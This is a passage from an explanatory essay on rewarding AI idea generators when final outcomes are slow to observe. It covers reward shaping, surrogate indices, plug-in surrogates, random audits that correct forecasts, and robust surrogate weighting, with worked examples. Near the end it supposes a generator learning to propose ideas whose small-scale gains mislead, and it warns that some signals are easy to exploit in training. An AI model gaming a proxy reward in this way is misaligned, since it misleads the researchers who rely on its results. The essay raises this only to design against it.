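After two steps the fragile idea is well ahead, with 0.448 against 0.124. The last payment removes the whole difference. This happens whatever the potentials are, because each one enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

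$$[\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2] = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

With $\Phi_3 = 0$, only the starting potential is left, and it is the same for every idea. If the sturdy idea earns a final reward of 1, worth 0.81 after discounting, it beats the fragile idea by 0.81, the same margin as without shaping. The best policy (rule for choosing what to do) therefore stays the same.

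The cancellation fails if the laboratory never runs the last step. The fragile idea then keeps its 0.448 in shaping rewards, which have become an ordinary intermediate reward. The cancellation also fails if the laboratory revises its estimate of progress halfway through and subtracts a different number from the one it added. Other kinds of bonus are even riskier because, according to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any bonus not of this form may change which policy is best, unless researchers know more about the task.

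Shaping can speed up learning, but it adds no information about the final outcome. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved this for several algorithms that estimate the future reward from each action. He showed that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets none but starts with the potentials added to its estimates. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial estimates, which the learner has to correct.

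Shaping may give no head start to a generator like the one Si and colleagues trained. GRPO gives each idea a single total reward and subtracts the batch average. If every idea starts from the same prompt, completed shaping adds the same constant to every total, and the subtraction removes it. Shaping is more promising for a system that makes a series of decisions about one project, such as whether to tune an idea or drop it, and gets separate credit for each decision.

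### Forecasting the outcome from several signals

A laboratory that can't wait for the final outcome may be able to forecast it. Susan Athey and three co-workers proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measurements into a forecast of a long-term outcome. Let $X$ be what researchers know about a case before treatment, $S$ the early measurements and $Y$ the final outcome. The index is

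$$h(x,s) = E[Y \mid X = x, S = s]$$

Researchers fit $h$ to old cases whose outcomes they know. In a new experiment, they measure only $S$, use $h$ to forecast each case's outcome, and subtract the average forecast for untreated cases from the average for treated cases.

Take two ideas tested on models of two sizes. The first improves the smaller model by 2.0 points and the larger by 1.0, and the second improves both by 1.2. Suppose past ideas show that the best forecast of the full-scale gain is 1.5 times the gain in the larger model minus half the gain in the smaller. The forecasts are then 0.5 and 1.2, so the index prefers the idea whose gain isn't fading. (These numbers are invented, and fitting curves across model sizes brought no such benefit in DataDecide.)

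*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* sets out three assumptions under which the forecast gives the right treatment effect. Ignorability means that, in the old data, treatment was as good as random among cases with the same $X$, and each kind of case had some chance of either treatment. A laboratory can meet this condition by running the same model with and without an idea. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's last criterion with background information added, means that once researchers know $X$ and $S$, knowing the treatment as well does not help them predict $Y$. An idea that makes only very large models unstable would violate this assumption. Comparability means that the relationship between $Y$ and the measurements is the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Training a generator on the index could change that relationship.

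Adding more signals to an index doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that wrote tests to catch known software bugs. The agents could check that a test failed on the faulty program. The researchers checked only afterwards whether it passed once the bug was fixed, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty program, 208 (28.8%) also met all three of these conditions.

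They then tested whether a language model's rating of the agent's work would improve a forecast that already used the visible result and the cost of the run. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one. Four smaller judges added no clear improvement. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 8), but simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, provided most of that gain. Comparing forecasts with and without a new early signal is a good way to decide whether it is worth adding, although a signal that improves forecasts may still be easy to exploit in training.

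### Plug-in surrogates

The surrogate index is awkward as an endpoint for a drug trial because it depends on patients' characteristics before treatment, which the drug can't change. A company could also influence the result by choosing which patients to enrol. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* therefore looks for a formula $f(S)$, fixed before the trial, that uses only measurements taken after treatment. Researchers can then analyse $f(S)$ as if it were the final outcome.

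The usual way to find such a formula is to predict the outcome as accurately as possible, which can favour measurements the treatment doesn't affect. The new methods instead try to match treatment effects:

$$\text{minimise } E\left[\left(\tau_Y(X) - \tau_f(X)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau_Y(X)$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome for patients with characteristics $X$, and $\tau_f(X)$ is its effect on the formula's value. The more successful method, surrogate sampling, uses old data to simulate each patient's early measurements with and without treatment. It then picks the formula whose differences in value between the two cases best match the forecast differences in outcome.

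In one set of simulations, where patients' characteristics affected both the surrogates and the outcome, the average true effect was 18.54. Ordinary linear regression on the surrogates missed it by 1.63 on average, a linear surrogate index by 0.04 and surrogate sampling by 0.03. The simulations were designed so that the assumptions held, so this comparison shows what the methods can do in favourable conditions.

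The researchers also used data from a randomised trial of early support for premature babies with low birth weight. They tried to estimate the effect on IQ at 36 months from measurements taken by 24 months. The effect was 6.47 points in the children held out for testing.

| Method | Average estimate (95% interval) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index, linear | 4.79 (−0.06 to 9.59) | 2.32 |
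| Surrogate index, decision tree | 6.27 (2.15 to 10.35) | 1.70 |
| Surrogate sampling | 5.49 (2.75 to 8.03) | 1.35 |

All the methods got the direction right a year early. The evidence that surrogate sampling is better is weak, because the intervals overlap heavily. The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers fitted and tested the formulas on children from the same trial, so comparability was hardly in doubt.

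For research ideas, $X$ would include the topic and wording of the proposal. A reward that depends only on experimental results can't be raised just by choosing a fashionable topic or sounding recent, which is an advantage over the predictors that Mule and colleagues trained. However, it also can't account for topics where small-scale gains usually disappear, unless the measurements show this pattern. It also has the index's problem with direct effects.

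### Correcting the forecast with random audits

Both kinds of forecast depend on assumptions that a laboratory can check only by measuring final outcomes. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use a random sample of such measurements to correct the reward. In their Audited Surrogate Bandit, each case first gets a forecast $h$ based on the surrogate. The algorithm then audits the case with a known probability $q$ and calculates

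$$\text{reward} = h + \frac{A}{q}(Y - h)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecast is 0.8, the audit probability is 0.1, and the idea would fail at full scale, so $Y = 0$. Without an audit the reward is 0.8. With one, it is $0.8 + 10 \times (0 - 0.8) = -7.2$. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-7.2) = 0$$

which is the true outcome. An idea that would succeed gets 0.8 or 2.8, and averages 1. Each audited case also makes the correction for the nine or so similar cases that nobody audited, which is why the formula divides by $q$.

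The average is right even if the forecast is very inaccurate, as long as the laboratory knows the audit probability, that probability is above zero, and the draw doesn't depend on the unseen outcome. An engineer who skips audits that seem likely to embarrass the team would break the last condition.

The weakness of this design is noise. For a given outcome, the standard deviation of the reward is

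$$|Y - h|\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

or 2.4 in the example, three times the size of the error being corrected. If the laboratory audits 1% of cases, it is about 8. A better forecast helps, because the same failed idea with a forecast of 0.1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 at the original audit rate. The surrogate still matters, then, but a bad one now mostly costs precision.

Engineers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, but this would undo most of the correction. If the audit probability is 0.02, an audited failure gets a reward of −39.2. Limiting that to −5 raises the average reward from 0 to 0.68, close to the faulty forecast of 0.8. GRPO also usually divides rewards by their spread in the batch, which breaks the exact guarantee because a single audit can change the divisor for every idea.

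### Choosing what to audit

Lee and Kosorok's method is for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks one of several actions and gets a reward. The learner compares a fixed list of policies. In each round, it acts, sees the surrogate, and then decides whether to audit the round by observing the final outcome. It can audit at most $B$ of the $T$ rounds.

An audit is useful when the competing policies would act differently and the outcome is hard to predict from the surrogate. If the policies would have acted the same way, the outcome gives no reason to choose one over another. The algorithm sets a basic audit probability based on how the policies' actions differ, then raises or lowers it according to how hard the outcome is to predict.

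Suppose half of the cases have a typical forecast error of 0.4 and the other half 0.1, and all are equally relevant. With an average audit rate of 10%, the best plan is to audit 16% of the first group and 4% of the second. Compared with auditing 10% of each group, this reduces the part of the variance that depends on auditing by about a quarter, from 0.85 to 0.625.

Seeing the surrogate first can help much more than this. Lee and Kosorok constructed a problem in which the surrogate shows whether the final outcome will be informative, but not which action is better. A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to audit can save its audits for the informative rounds. With 100,000 rounds and 100 audits, it loses at most half a unit of reward on average. A learner that must decide before seeing the surrogate loses at least 125 units in the worst case. The problem is artificial, but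 a research laboratory could be in a similar position when a small experiment gives an ambiguous result and a large run would resolve the ambiguity.

The general guarantee concerns regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy on the list. With $K$ actions and $N$ policies, it is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{T}{B}}\right)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The bracket equals 2 when the learner audits everything, 3 when it audits a quarter of the cases and about 8 when it audits 2%. The bound holds with high probability even if the forecast is wrong. Lee and Kosorok also proved that there are problems where no method can avoid the $\sqrt{T/B}$ growth, so clever auditing can't fully make up for a small budget.

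In a simulation with 8 actions, 256 policies, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 audits, the algorithm had substantially lower regret than versions that used only policy disagreement or only forecast error. It also did better than auditing at random or using all the audits at the beginning.

A second test used KuaiRec, a dataset of people watching short videos. In each of 22,417 rounds, the learner recommended one of five videos. The surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the final outcome was the share of the video they watched. Using the surrogate to redirect audits helped most clearly when the audit budget covered 4% to 8% of rounds. At 2%, an initial period of auditing everything had used 77% of the budget, leaving little to redirect. At some budgets, the method lost less reward during learning but ended with a policy that was hardly better.

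These tests are encouraging, but recommending one of five videos is very different from generating research ideas. The researchers also fitted the forecasting models beforehand on separate KuaiRec data, and each audit returned its result immediately, whereas a large training run may take weeks.

### Caution when conditions change

Old audits may also mislead when a laboratory changes topics. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* deals with two sources of uncertainty in the medical version of this problem, in which researchers study a surrogate in one trial and want to use it in different kinds of patients.

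One problem is that nobody sees the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial shows the distribution of results in each group, but not how to pair treated and untreated results for each patient. The surrogate may look useful under some pairings and misleading under others. The method scores a surrogate by how much it reduces the squared error in predicting each patient's benefit, compared with predicting zero. It then chooses the formula with the best score under the worst pairing its assumptions allow.

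With one surrogate, the score is $2\beta c - \beta^2 g$, where $\beta$ is the weight given to the surrogate, $c$ is the average product of the effects on the surrogate and the outcome, and $g$ is the average squared effect on the surrogate. Suppose $g = 1$ and the data are consistent with any $c$ from 0.2 to 0.5. The cautious weight, 0.2, guarantees a score of at least 0.04. If $c$ could be as low as −0.1, any nonzero weight could make the score negative, so the method gives the surrogate zero weight.

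The other source of uncertainty is that the new patients may be older or sicker than those in the earlier trial, for example. The method gives more weight to patients in the earlier trial who resemble the new ones. This works only if patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in both settings, and if the earlier trial included enough patients like the new ones.

A positive worst-case score guarantees that the treatment's effects on the weighted surrogate and on the outcome are positively aligned across patients, under every pairing considered. This does not by itself rule out the surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate improves on average but health declines. Suppose half of the patients gain 2 units on the surrogate and 1 unit of health, while the others lose 1 unit on the surrogate and 2 units of health. The effects are aligned in every patient, yet on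 average the surrogate improves by 0.5 and health declines by 0.5. A score of zero means that the data can't establish that the surrogate is safe in this sense, but it doesn't prove that the surrogate is bad.

The researchers tried the method on kidney disease, using the change in kidney filtration over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. They learned the formula separately from each of three trials and used it to predict the treatment effect in a fourth, where the directly measured effect was 1.66 (standard error 0.72). With the formula from one trial, the cautious method predicted 1.25 and a standard method predicted 1.46. With the formula from another, the cautious method made no use of the surrogate and predicted almost zero, while the standard method predicted 3.88 with a standard error of 8.42. The cautious method avoided a wild estimate in that case, but its prediction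 was also wrong. One target trial is not enough to show which method is more accurate.

An AI laboratory needs less of the first kind of caution because it can test a model both ways. The reweighting may help when a generator shifts toward topics that were rare in the old records. But it doesn't cover a generator that learns to propose changes with misleading small-scale gains on the same topics, because the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome has then changed too.

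### A thousand small experiments and twenty large ones

Suppose an idea generator proposes 1,000 ideas, and the laboratory can test all of them in small experiments but only 20 in large ones. A hundred ideas pass the small experiment. Based on old records, the laboratory forecasts that 40% of the ideas that passed would hold up in a large experiment, as would 2% of those that failed. The true figures, which the laboratory doesn't know, are 20% and 5%.

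If the laboratory gave all 20 large runs to ideas that passed, about four would succeed, and it would learn that its forecast for this group was too high. It would learn nothing about the other 900 ideas, even though they include 45 of the 65 good ones.

Dividing the runs equally, with ten random ideas from each group, gives the following rewards.

| | Passed the small experiment | Failed the small experiment |
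|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 100 | 900 |
| Forecast, and reward without an audit | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Chance of an audit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |
| Reward if an audited idea succeeds | 6.40 | 88.22 |
| Reward if an audited idea fails | −3.60 | −1.78 |
| True average reward | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A laboratory has to audit some rejected ideas because the correction can't work when the audit probability is zero. If it corrected only the values of passing ideas, it would value them at 0.20 and rejected ideas at 0.02, a tenfold difference when the real one is fourfold. Training would then push too hard toward ideas that pass the small experiment, and the laboratory would never see the evidence that this is a mistake, repeating the error that nearly kept interferon-gamma from patients.

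Lee and Kosorok's algorithm guards against this by setting a minimum audit probability before observing the surrogate, and staying above it whenever an outcome could help compare policies. For 1,000 cases and 20 audits, this minimum averages about 0.2%, so about two of the audits would be protected from a misleading small experiment. That is little protection for 900 rejected ideas, and a laboratory that suspects its surrogate of missing good ones should probably reserve more audits for them.

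Finding good ideas now conflicts with learning how to reward them. On average, the ten runs on passing ideas should yield two successes, and the ten on rejected ideas should yield 0.5. Large runs on the rejected group therefore give up some expected successes now to improve the reward. Some rejected ideas failed only because their code crashed, and an engineer would have to repair the code before a large run could test them.

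Ten audits per group are far too few to use the individual rewards directly. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten rejected ideas succeeds, which would make the group look even worse than the forecast did. If one does succeed, the generator gets a reward of 88 for an idea that may not be unusually good. It would be safer to pool the audits and correct each group's average. Even then, one batch would give an estimated difference of 0.15 between the true success rates, with a standard error of about 0.14. Training is meant to change the generator's ideas, but if they stayed much the same over ten batches, pooling those batches would cut the standard error to about 0.05.

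Lin and colleagues came closest to this design when they updated their predictor with real experiments. Those runs were small, however, and covered only proposals the predictor had rated highly, so they gave no information about good proposals it had rated poorly. No one has tested whether audit-weighted rewards would train a language model stably, how much a delay of several weeks would hurt, or whether a surrogate index fitted to old ideas would stay accurate once a generator was trained to maximise it. The audit rule would take fairly little compute to try first on a collection like DataDecide, where the full-scale results already exist. Researchers could hide all but a few of those results, let the algorithm choose which to reveal, and see how often it found the right recipe.
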